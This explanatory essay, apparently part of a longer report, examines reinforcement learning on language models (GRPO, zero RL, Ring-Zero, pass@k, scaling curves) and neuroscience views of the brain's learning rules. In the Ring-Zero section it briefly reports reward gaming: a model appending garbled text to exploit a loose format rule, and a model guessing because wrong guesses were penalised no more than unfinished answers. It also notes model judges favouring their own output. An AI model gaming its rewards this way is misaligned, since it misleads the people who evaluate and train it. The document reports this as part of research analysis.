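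Whether these improvements count against the claim that a simple algorithm plus computation is enough depends on what each one changed. A better optimizer or a more stable network refines the simple algorithm, which is still gradient descent on the error of predicting the next token. Neither adds any knowledge of grammar or chemistry, and if its only effect is to save a fixed proportion of computation, a developer with a larger budget could have done without it. An innovation whose benefit grows with scale is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the computation needed to replace it soon exceeds any budget. Reinforcement learning is a second learning rule, though it is also short and general. The 12-fold gain from data is the hardest to reconcile with the claim, because it came from people choosing the training text or training a classifier to choose it. For example, GPT-2's training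 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

### Human text as a built-in bias

That choice of training text is part of the larger objection that the text itself is human knowledge. Whether such knowledge enters through code or data hardly matters to the question of what a simple algorithm can do by itself.

Training on text also introduces a statistical bias. Suppose 60% of the pages that mention a popular myth repeat it as fact. An ideal predictor gives the myth a probability of 60%, and training on more pages of the same kind only brings a model closer to that figure. The figure is an unbiased estimate of what people write, but as an estimate of what is true, it has an error that averaging can't remove. Stephanie Lin and colleagues observed this in 2021, when they asked language models 817 questions that people often get wrong. The largest models were generally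 the least truthful, because they had learned the misconceptions better. Later training has reduced the problem by changing the objective.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) draws the strongest conclusion from such worries about imitation, which its title states. They argue that text mostly records the results of reasoning and leaves out the steps. A network that only has to predict the next token can exploit superficial regularities, such as a plus sign tending to follow a number, without learning to add. In their view, later training with rewards then starts from a poor place and cannot escape it. They want to follow the example of AlphaGo Zero and its successor, which surpassed AlphaGo without learning from human games.

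They support this with three experiments. In the first, they asked six language models to write very simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and worked examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was about 12% in one language and 29% in the other. In the first language, even with ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 13% of the time and never sorted five items correctly. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six trained with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, printed the words 65% of the time and copied its input 95% of the time, but sorted correctly only 1% of the time. In the second language, no model exceeded 2% on factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

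The second experiment used Go on a 9-by-9 board. One program learned from rewards alone. Another imitated games by top players and then learned from rewards, with a penalty for straying from what it had imitated, as is common with language models. The first program beat the second in 92% of games when the penalty was strong and 66% when it was weaker.

In the third, a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had to identify which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one.

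| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 88% | 89% |
| Imitation of answers, then rewards | 100% | 80% |
| Rewards only | 94% | 93% |

The model that had imitated bare answers stopped writing out its reasoning, and rewards did not bring the habit back.

These results make a good case against imitating answers without their steps and against tying a model too closely to what it imitated, but not against pretraining. All the models in the table, including the one that did best, had learned from human text first, and so had o1. In Go, the advantage shrank as the penalty loosened. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty the two programs could eventually reach the same policy, but they argue that language models need it because they otherwise learn to produce gibberish that happens to earn rewards. In the experiments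 by Qiu and colleagues, however, evolution strategies did not need one, so the need for a penalty may depend on the training method.

Later events also count against the idea that imitation limits a model to what people have already worked out. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that its models had found, and gw infers that the model responsible shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra or was Astra itself. Even if next-token prediction imposes such a limit, rewards and computation evidently got the model past it, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

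Training that starts from rewards alone faces the same difficulty that stopped REINFORCE in the example of 20 correct choices. Han and colleagues put a language model's vocabulary at about 40,000 tokens, so a model that writes at random has one chance in about 10⁴⁶ of producing a particular ten-token answer. They therefore propose starting with artificial puzzles that use only a few symbols, then moving the network's middle layers into a language model. They also want a short context window and a separate memory, to keep the network's knowledge separate from its reasoning.

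Each of these proposals replaces a bias from human text with one that researchers design. Han and colleagues concede that puzzles may not transfer to language if researchers choose them badly, and that collecting experience on the fly may require too much computation for large models. They also discuss the view that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable. For example, a person who reads that the coffee was too hot to hold may expect a porcelain cup instead of a metal one, and it is hard to say whether that is memory or inference. The experiments do not test the main proposal, because training a language model from scratch with rewards was still too difficult to attempt.

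## Reinforcement learning on language models without human solutions

Han and colleagues could not train a language model from rewards alone, because a network that writes at random almost never produces a correct answer. Zero RL avoids this problem by starting with a pretrained model. It then skips the usual next step of training the model to imitate worked solutions, and has it learn from its own attempts instead. Zero RL is the most direct recent test of whether a simple algorithm can succeed with enough computation. Its update rule is little more than REINFORCE with a baseline, and researchers have now applied it to a network with a trillion parameters.

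### Rewards that a program can check

A program can check a model's answer to a math problem by comparing it with a stored one, and can check the model's code by running it on a set of tests. Researchers call training on the results of such checks RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 if a response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

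Because checking an attempt takes little compute, models can generate almost unlimited new attempts, as in self-play. New questions don't come from computation in the same way, and people wrote most of the mathematics problems that developers use, along with the answers.

A fixed rule also stays reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, unlike a learned reward. Developers of chatbots often train a second network to predict human ratings. Because its predictions are reliable only for familiar kinds of text, they also penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behavior. Liu and colleagues drop this penalty because their reward comes from a program that compares two numbers.

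### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies, is the standard algorithm for this kind of training. One update has four steps.

1. The model writes G different answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
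4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Each answer's contribution is an average over its tokens.

GRPO clips the update as PPO does. It uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so developers do not have to train a critic, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The table shows how strongly the update pushes on each token, in thousandths. In the last column, the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, and every answer's advantage is divided by the same 1,000 tokens.

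| Answer | Tokens | Reward | GRPO, push per token | Dr. GRPO, push per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 8.66 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | −2.89 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.25 |

If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another to the same question, GRPO penalizes each of its tokens a tenth as much. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias, which favors short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

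Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second bias, toward very hard and very easy questions, because their rewards vary less. If the model solves one question in 8 of 16 attempts and another in 1 of 16, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so the division roughly doubles the harder question's weight relative to the other's.

Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". What remains is easy to check, because

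rᵢ − mean of all G rewards = (1 − 1/G) × (rᵢ − mean of the other rewards)

The other answers do not depend on answer i, so their mean is a valid baseline. Without clipping, the expected update is therefore (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the pass rate, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. With G = 16 answers, the expected update is about 6% smaller than the true gradient but has the same direction.

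*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that in large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces the gradient of p, the pass rate on a question, with the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Under this altered objective, raising the pass rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Drawing more samples only makes GRPO follow the altered objective more exactly.

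In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO reasoned about as well as GRPO but wrote much shorter wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in five popular implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't divide by length. The difficulty bias may matter less. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by each question's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that all three performed similarly.

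Neither version learns anything from a question the model always gets wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all the rewards in a group are 0, so are all the advantages. With a pass rate of 1%, all the attempts in a group of 16 fail 85% of the time. Zero RL therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

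### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that this could work on a large scale. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, using GRPO with one reward for correct answers and another for following a set format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, the American school competition, rose from 15.6% early in training to 77.9%, according to DeepSeek's figures quoted in OpenTrain's *GRPO for Reasoning-Model Post-Training*. The RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues.

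The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it more often reconsidered what it had written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" often mark these reconsiderations, and that DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which the ability emerged.

Liu and colleagues question how much of this was new. They gave the original DeepSeek-V3 model 500 mathematics problems, and it produced phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" without any RL. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did. Some of the growth in response length could also have come from GRPO's length bias.

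Liu and colleagues found a problem with attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, most of which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% on five mathematics tests when it received only the question, but 0% when the question came in DeepSeek's prompt format. A team that starts with that format could credit reinforcement learning with abilities the model already had but the format suppressed. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, in which case these experiments were not really free of human solutions.

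Pretraining also affects how much RL can improve a model. A small Llama model gained little from RL at first but much more after further pretraining on mathematical text. DeepSeek's result is still impressive because a reward for correct answers turned occasional successes into fairly reliable ones without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems.

### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero* (July 2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues from Ant Group and several Chinese universities applied zero RL to two pretrained models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model uses 63 billion and the smaller uses 7.4 billion.

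The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over 64 runs. HMMT is the other school competition mentioned earlier, and IMOAnswerBench is a set of olympiad-style problems. GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| 104 billion, first RL stage | 71.2 | 65.3 | 50.3 | – |
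| 1 trillion, first RL stage | 89.1 | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| 1 trillion, self-distillation | 92.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| 1 trillion, second RL stage | 93.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 98.3 | 96.7 | 91.4 |

Tang and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of frontier models. That is roughly true of AIME, but on the harder tests their model scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.5.

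The larger model needed only 3,600 training steps in the first stage to reach its score, while the smaller one had 5,200. But the larger model uses about 8.5 times as much computation per token, so if the answers were of similar length, its run took roughly six times as much computation, and its pretraining also took more.

When the team trained the smaller pretrained model to imitate solutions from a first-stage RL expert, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, 15 points higher than it had scored after its own RL. A model of that size could therefore learn much better reasoning than it had found through its own trial and error. This fits Tang and colleagues' explanation that size helped because a larger model has more knowledge to draw on when it explores.

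They report five behaviors that the larger model developed without instruction. It divided its work into numbered steps, checked its results, and tried several approaches to a problem before answering. It also commented on its own work in the style of an internet forum, complaining of a "brain fart" or calling an idea "genius". The fifth behavior, which they call context anxiety, was to stop and guess when an answer grew long. When asked to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal, the model started systematically, then gave up and guessed 20, although the correct number is 110.

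The 104-billion-parameter model had needed a hand-designed reward to encourage it to structure its answers and check its own work. The trillion-parameter model did both without one. Tang and colleagues present this as an example of Sutton's "bitter lesson", because scale had made a human heuristic redundant.

These behaviors probably came from pretraining. Tang and colleagues trace the forum language to the pretraining text, which also contains plenty of numbered steps and checked calculations. In one of their examples, the model checks its result against a standard formula for the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, which it must have learned from people. RL made such habits more frequent because they helped to earn rewards or, in the case of guessing, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than an unfinished answer.

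### How much design the pipeline contains

Tang and colleagues describe their method as minimal, but it has four phases.

1. The first RL stage clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities at 5, penalizes drift from an earlier version of the model, and counts every token equally. The maximum answer length starts at about 4,000 tokens and doubles every 800 steps until it reaches 64,000.
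2. In self-distillation, the trained model answers each question several times. The team keeps the shortest correct answer, has the model cut redundant parts, and trains the original pretrained model to imitate the result.
3. The second RL stage drops the drift penalty and divides each answer's contribution by its length.
4. The third RL stage sorts questions into three levels of difficulty, with different length limits and instructions, so that users can choose how long the model should reason.

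The middle two phases raised the score on the February 2026 HMMT from 66.2% to 78.1%. The third RL stage added flexibility but slightly lowered some scores.

Other parts of the design kept training from failing. The program that generates answers and the program that computes updates round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In tests on the smaller model, this mismatch made the standard method collapse within about 800 steps, while a corrected ratio and higher precision in two places kept training stable. Under a loose format rule, the model also learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, so the team then gave it no reward unless it stopped after the answer.

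Hardly any of this pipeline depends on knowledge of mathematics. Clipping, precision and growing length limits would suit programming or chemistry just as well, and no part of the pipeline specifies how to prove a theorem. In this sense, the result supports Sutton. But the preference for short answers and the order of the stages are human judgments about reasoning and training, and they improved the results considerably. The claim that heuristics are redundant holds only for the particular reward that the larger model did without. The team had the resources to test its other design choices only on the smaller model, so the experiments do not show which of them the larger model needed.

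The design is still unsettled, as the treatment of answer length shows. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by length makes wrong answers longer, so they removed the division. Tang and colleagues found that answers kept growing without it, even on easy questions, and restored the division to stop the growth. They attribute the growth to longer answers receiving more credit. But their reward is the same for a correct answer of any length, so the exact gradient gives extra tokens no credit of their own. Either longer answers were correct more often, or another part of the method, such as reusing each batch for many updates, distorted the gradient estimate.

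### Discovery or sharpening

RL may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers use a measure called pass@k to tell these apart. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem X half the time and problem Y 1% of the time. RL raises its success rate on X to 95% but lowers its rate on Y to 0.01%. The average pass@1, which reflects ordinary use, rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, however, the pretrained model has a 92% chance of solving Y and the RL model only 2.5%. The average pass@256 therefore falls from 96% to 51%, because the RL model solves a narrower range of problems.

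*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found that RL models did better than the models they started from when given few attempts, but that the starting models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, in contrast, did increase the range of problems it could solve.

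With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The pretrained model had solved 25, and for 24 of these at least one solution was sound. The team concludes that RL selects among reasoning paths that the pretrained model already contains.

Taken strictly, this would be true of any RL on a language model, because the model gives every string of tokens some probability and so would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their pretrained models succeeded within 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. If RL raised the probability of a solution from one in a billion to one in two, most people would call that a new ability.

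Several later studies found gains of that kind, though smaller. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it with 1,024 attempts per problem. Their mathematics results mostly matched those of Yue and colleagues. On BoxNet, a different kind of reasoning task that the model had rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

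They also sorted solutions by strategy. After RL, the model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence that the model invented new strategies, because 16 attempts would usually miss a strategy that the original model uses 1% of the time.

The difficulty of the training problems seems to explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled setting that RL extends the range of problems a model can solve only if pretraining covered the task thinly and the training problems are just within the model's reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the model could not solve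 in 256 attempts became solvable during RL, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult tests above its original level.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that sharpening occurs when a model has already seen solutions to the same questions. In that paper, RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in mathematics, and the crossover they found often came after more than 32 attempts.

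Longer training may help too. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that such training stopped helping after about 3,000 steps, but that the model began to improve again when the number of answers per question was raised from 16 to 512.

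They attribute this to updates that can lower the probability of correct answers missing from the sample. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, small groups sometimes made correct tokens less likely, and very large groups eliminated these losses. Extra samples therefore protect rare solutions as well as reducing noise. However, the model had already learned to reason before this training, so this was not zero RL.

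*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) is more skeptical about models of this kind. Yang compared 20 RL models with the reasoning models they came from and separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the original model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. When the limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5% held up under further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

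*Ring-Zero* suggests that each side is describing part of the same process. Early in the first RL stage, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it had previously missed in 1,024 attempts. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues call these the discovery and sharpening phases. A study that compares only the start and end of training, or uses a model that has already been through discovery, could easily miss the first phase.

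They also call the pretrained model's knowledge a rigid upper bound, but their evidence does not establish this. A plateau in one training run shows the limit of that run, with its particular questions and answer lengths. Cai and colleagues moved such a limit with a little outside help, though this means their method is no longer zero RL. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a stronger model's solutions, and then returned to RL. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas RL alone had lowered it by 0.5. The roughly 60 solutions per model probably contain too little mathematics for new knowledge to explain the gain. More likely, they helped the models reach solutions they could already nearly find.

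*KARL* (2026) found that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve without such examples when the model acts as a search agent, which looks up information over several steps. After three rounds of training, the model scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with 16. Overall, the evidence indicates that RL can discover solutions, but mainly ones the model was already close to finding. It also indicates that ordinary training on familiar mathematics soon turns into sharpening, which only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

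### How performance grows with computation

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL on language models scales. Pretraining loss follows a power law, but they found that the pass rate on new questions of the same kind follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, C is the computation used for RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

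For instance, with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60 and B = 2, the pass rate is 0.40 at C_mid, 0.52 at twice that amount of computation, 0.58 at four times and 0.596 at ten times. After that, more training barely increases the pass rate unless something raises A.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes levelled off at lower performance, so a developer who chose by early results could pick a worse method.

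Several changes raised the ceiling:

- Calculating the last layer's outputs more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, because it reduced the mismatch between the programs that generate answers and compute updates. This mismatch can bias the updates, which would explain why more training did not make up for it.
- Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate.
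- Larger batches were also slower at first and better in the end.
- A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL computation.

Other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages or schedule the generation of answers, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The distinction between changing the ceiling and changing the speed is not always sharp. When the team combined the best choices and then removed them one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed.

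These experiments included some imitation of solutions before RL, so they are not exactly zero RL. But they support *Ring-Zero*'s finding that a larger pretrained model raises the limit, and they show that adding computation to RL alone eventually stops improving performance. Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for curves of this shape, in which RL gradually shifts probability between existing strategies. They also found that how well such curves predict later performance depends on the training data and the subject tested.

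### Frontier systems

The most capable systems combine pretraining with RL on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

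Like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, the proof goes beyond what people had already worked out, but it provides little evidence about the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from RL, or how many human-written solutions the companies used. Mowshowitz (November 2026) also reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until near the end. But proof checking suits RL as a reward, since a program can check a Lean proof even when nobody knows the answer in advance.

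Results on ordinary professional work are much weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

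In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. RL is likely to produce such a gap because no program can reliably check, for instance, whether a research report asks the right question. Developers have to use people, who are slow and expensive, or another model. A model judge may have systematic preferences, and training on more of its judgments only teaches those preferences more exactly. Epoch, for example, found models favoring their own output over better work by people.

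*Ring-Zero* also used a model as a judge once its problems became too hard to grade by simple matching. That judge had a reference answer to compare against, which open-ended tasks do not provide.

Skills learned on checkable problems might still carry over to other work. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not generally improve its performance on other tasks.

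## The human brain and machine-discovered learning rules

People wrote the learning rules behind AlphaZero, GPT-3 and zero RL, while natural selection produced the brain's. Computers can now search for learning rules in a loosely similar way. In both cases, a slow outer search shapes a faster learner, and either the search or the learner could be the "simple algorithm" in the claim about general intelligence.

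### The case for one learning algorithm

In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain begins with a general learning algorithm, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns everything else. He contrasts this with the view, popular in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialized programs that evolved for tasks such as recognizing faces and choosing mates.

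Much of the evidence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most complex thought. It has five or six layers of neurons and a similar structure throughout, whether a region processes sight or sound. Regions can also take on new functions. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed the edge-detecting cells typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process these echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

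Comparisons between species suggest that scale matters too. In 2012, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, because it has roughly 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. A chimpanzee's brain is less than a third as large. Zador (2019) is the best-known opponent of the idea that animals rely on a general learning algorithm, but in *A critique of pure learning* he also sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's.

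These findings support the idea of a general algorithm, but they don't show that it is simple. Human and chimpanzee brains share whatever evolution built into their common ancestor, so comparing them shows what size adds to a good design but not how much design was already there. Regions of the cortex are also not fully interchangeable. Zador notes that people who lose a particular area involved in recognizing faces never fully recover that ability.

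Nobody knows the brain's learning rule. In 1989 Francis Crick criticized the idea that the brain uses backpropagation to compute gradients, and many scientists have since believed that it cannot. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* disputes this and points to long-standing proposals for how it could. Cannell's later essay *Magna Alta Doctrina* argues that researchers had found most of the necessary learning algorithms long ago and only needed to refine and scale them. The success of artificial networks makes this plausible, but it is not direct evidence about the brain.

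### A general learner with innate rewards

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, sees the brain as a general learner combined with a good deal of innate structure. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts out nearly useless and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies reflexes, goals and rewards.

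The steering subsystem evolved to reward intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and company, much as OpenAI Five's designers rewarded killing enemies and collecting gold. An animal rewarded only for surviving and reproducing would learn too late. These rewards differ between species. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, though the learning parts of their brains have similar structures.

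Hardwired circuits, however, cannot recognize most of what people care about. A scientist may feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a respected colleague, but no innate circuit can represent "colleague". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of "Thought Assessors", each of which learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to laugh. In babies, tickling or peekaboo triggers that signal by combining a hint of danger with overall safety. As the assessor learns which thoughts come before laughter, more abstract situations can also trigger laughter, such as a joke about an awkward dinner.

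Some evidence supports the theory. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's detailed evolved design is for steering. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the fly's learning center, so a brain can evidently use many training signals at once. However, Asterisk concedes that the theory's details are far from validated and that testing them would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

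If Byrnes is right, the brain's learning rule could be simple while its reward function is very complicated. A developer who copied only the rule would get a system that could learn a lot but had no reason to learn language or cooperation.

### What a genome can specify

Zador thinks most animal behavior is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Innate skill gives a species an advantage. If two species perform equally well as adults, but one reaches 98% of that performance at birth while the other reaches 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second.

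The genome cannot store a finished brain, though. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, so the brain's wiring diagram is roughly 600,000 times too large to fit in it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It forces the genome to encode general rules for growing connections, and he suggests that such rules are more likely to suit many tasks. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome can specify every connection.

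The calculation rules out a genome that specifies every connection but leaves plenty of room for built-in structure. If only 1% of the genome described how to wire and train the brain, that would still be 60 million bits, or 7.5 megabytes. By comparison, the rule for gradient descent fits on one line. Cannell replies that evolution finds short solutions more easily and that every additional bit is a disadvantage, but he admits that these pressures are hard to quantify.

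Zador also thinks people misread the comparison between machines and children. One system that answers questions about pictures trained on more than ten million labeled examples. A child asking one question per second would need almost four months without a break to get as many answers. But the child's genome already reflects the lives of quadrillions of ancestors, so training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and the learning a child does.

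Zador's examples are strongest for animals with short childhoods. Gwern Branwen notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that human babies cannot crawl until more than 5,000 hours after birth. Branwen also considers attempts to trace complicated social behavior to many innate modules a complete failure. Zador calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Humans, the species with the most general intelligence, therefore seem to depend least on fully formed innate skills, though innate rewards and ways of learning may still matter a great deal.

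### What happens when people lose their prior knowledge

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much adults depend on what they already know. Players had to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies, but they weren't told the goal. The team changed the graphics to hide particular kinds of information while keeping the underlying game the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

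| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All visual knowledge useless | 20 | 40 |

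General assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike, helped people more than specific facts, such as what a key is for. When people could use none of this knowledge, they explored almost at random. So many gave up before finishing that the team had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the average time of 20 minutes may be too low.

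As a check, Dubey and colleagues tested an RL agent with a built-in reward for curiosity, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about four million with either. But hiding the similarity between objects made the agent take nearly twice as long. The team attributes this to the agent's convolutional network, which treats similar patterns alike.

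In the smaller game, with normal graphics, people were about 1,300 times as efficient as the agent, and with unfamiliar graphics about 600 times. Losing all visual knowledge made people 11 times slower in the full game. If it slowed them as much in the smaller game, they would still be over 100 times faster than the agent. Some of this advantage must come from knowledge the experiment left intact, such as how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals. The rest could come from a better learning algorithm, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

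The result also cannot show whether the knowledge was innate. Infants have a basic notion of objects at two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but do not recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Much of this development could be learned. The result therefore supports Zador less than it first appears to, though it shows that an adult is a poor example of an unbiased learner.

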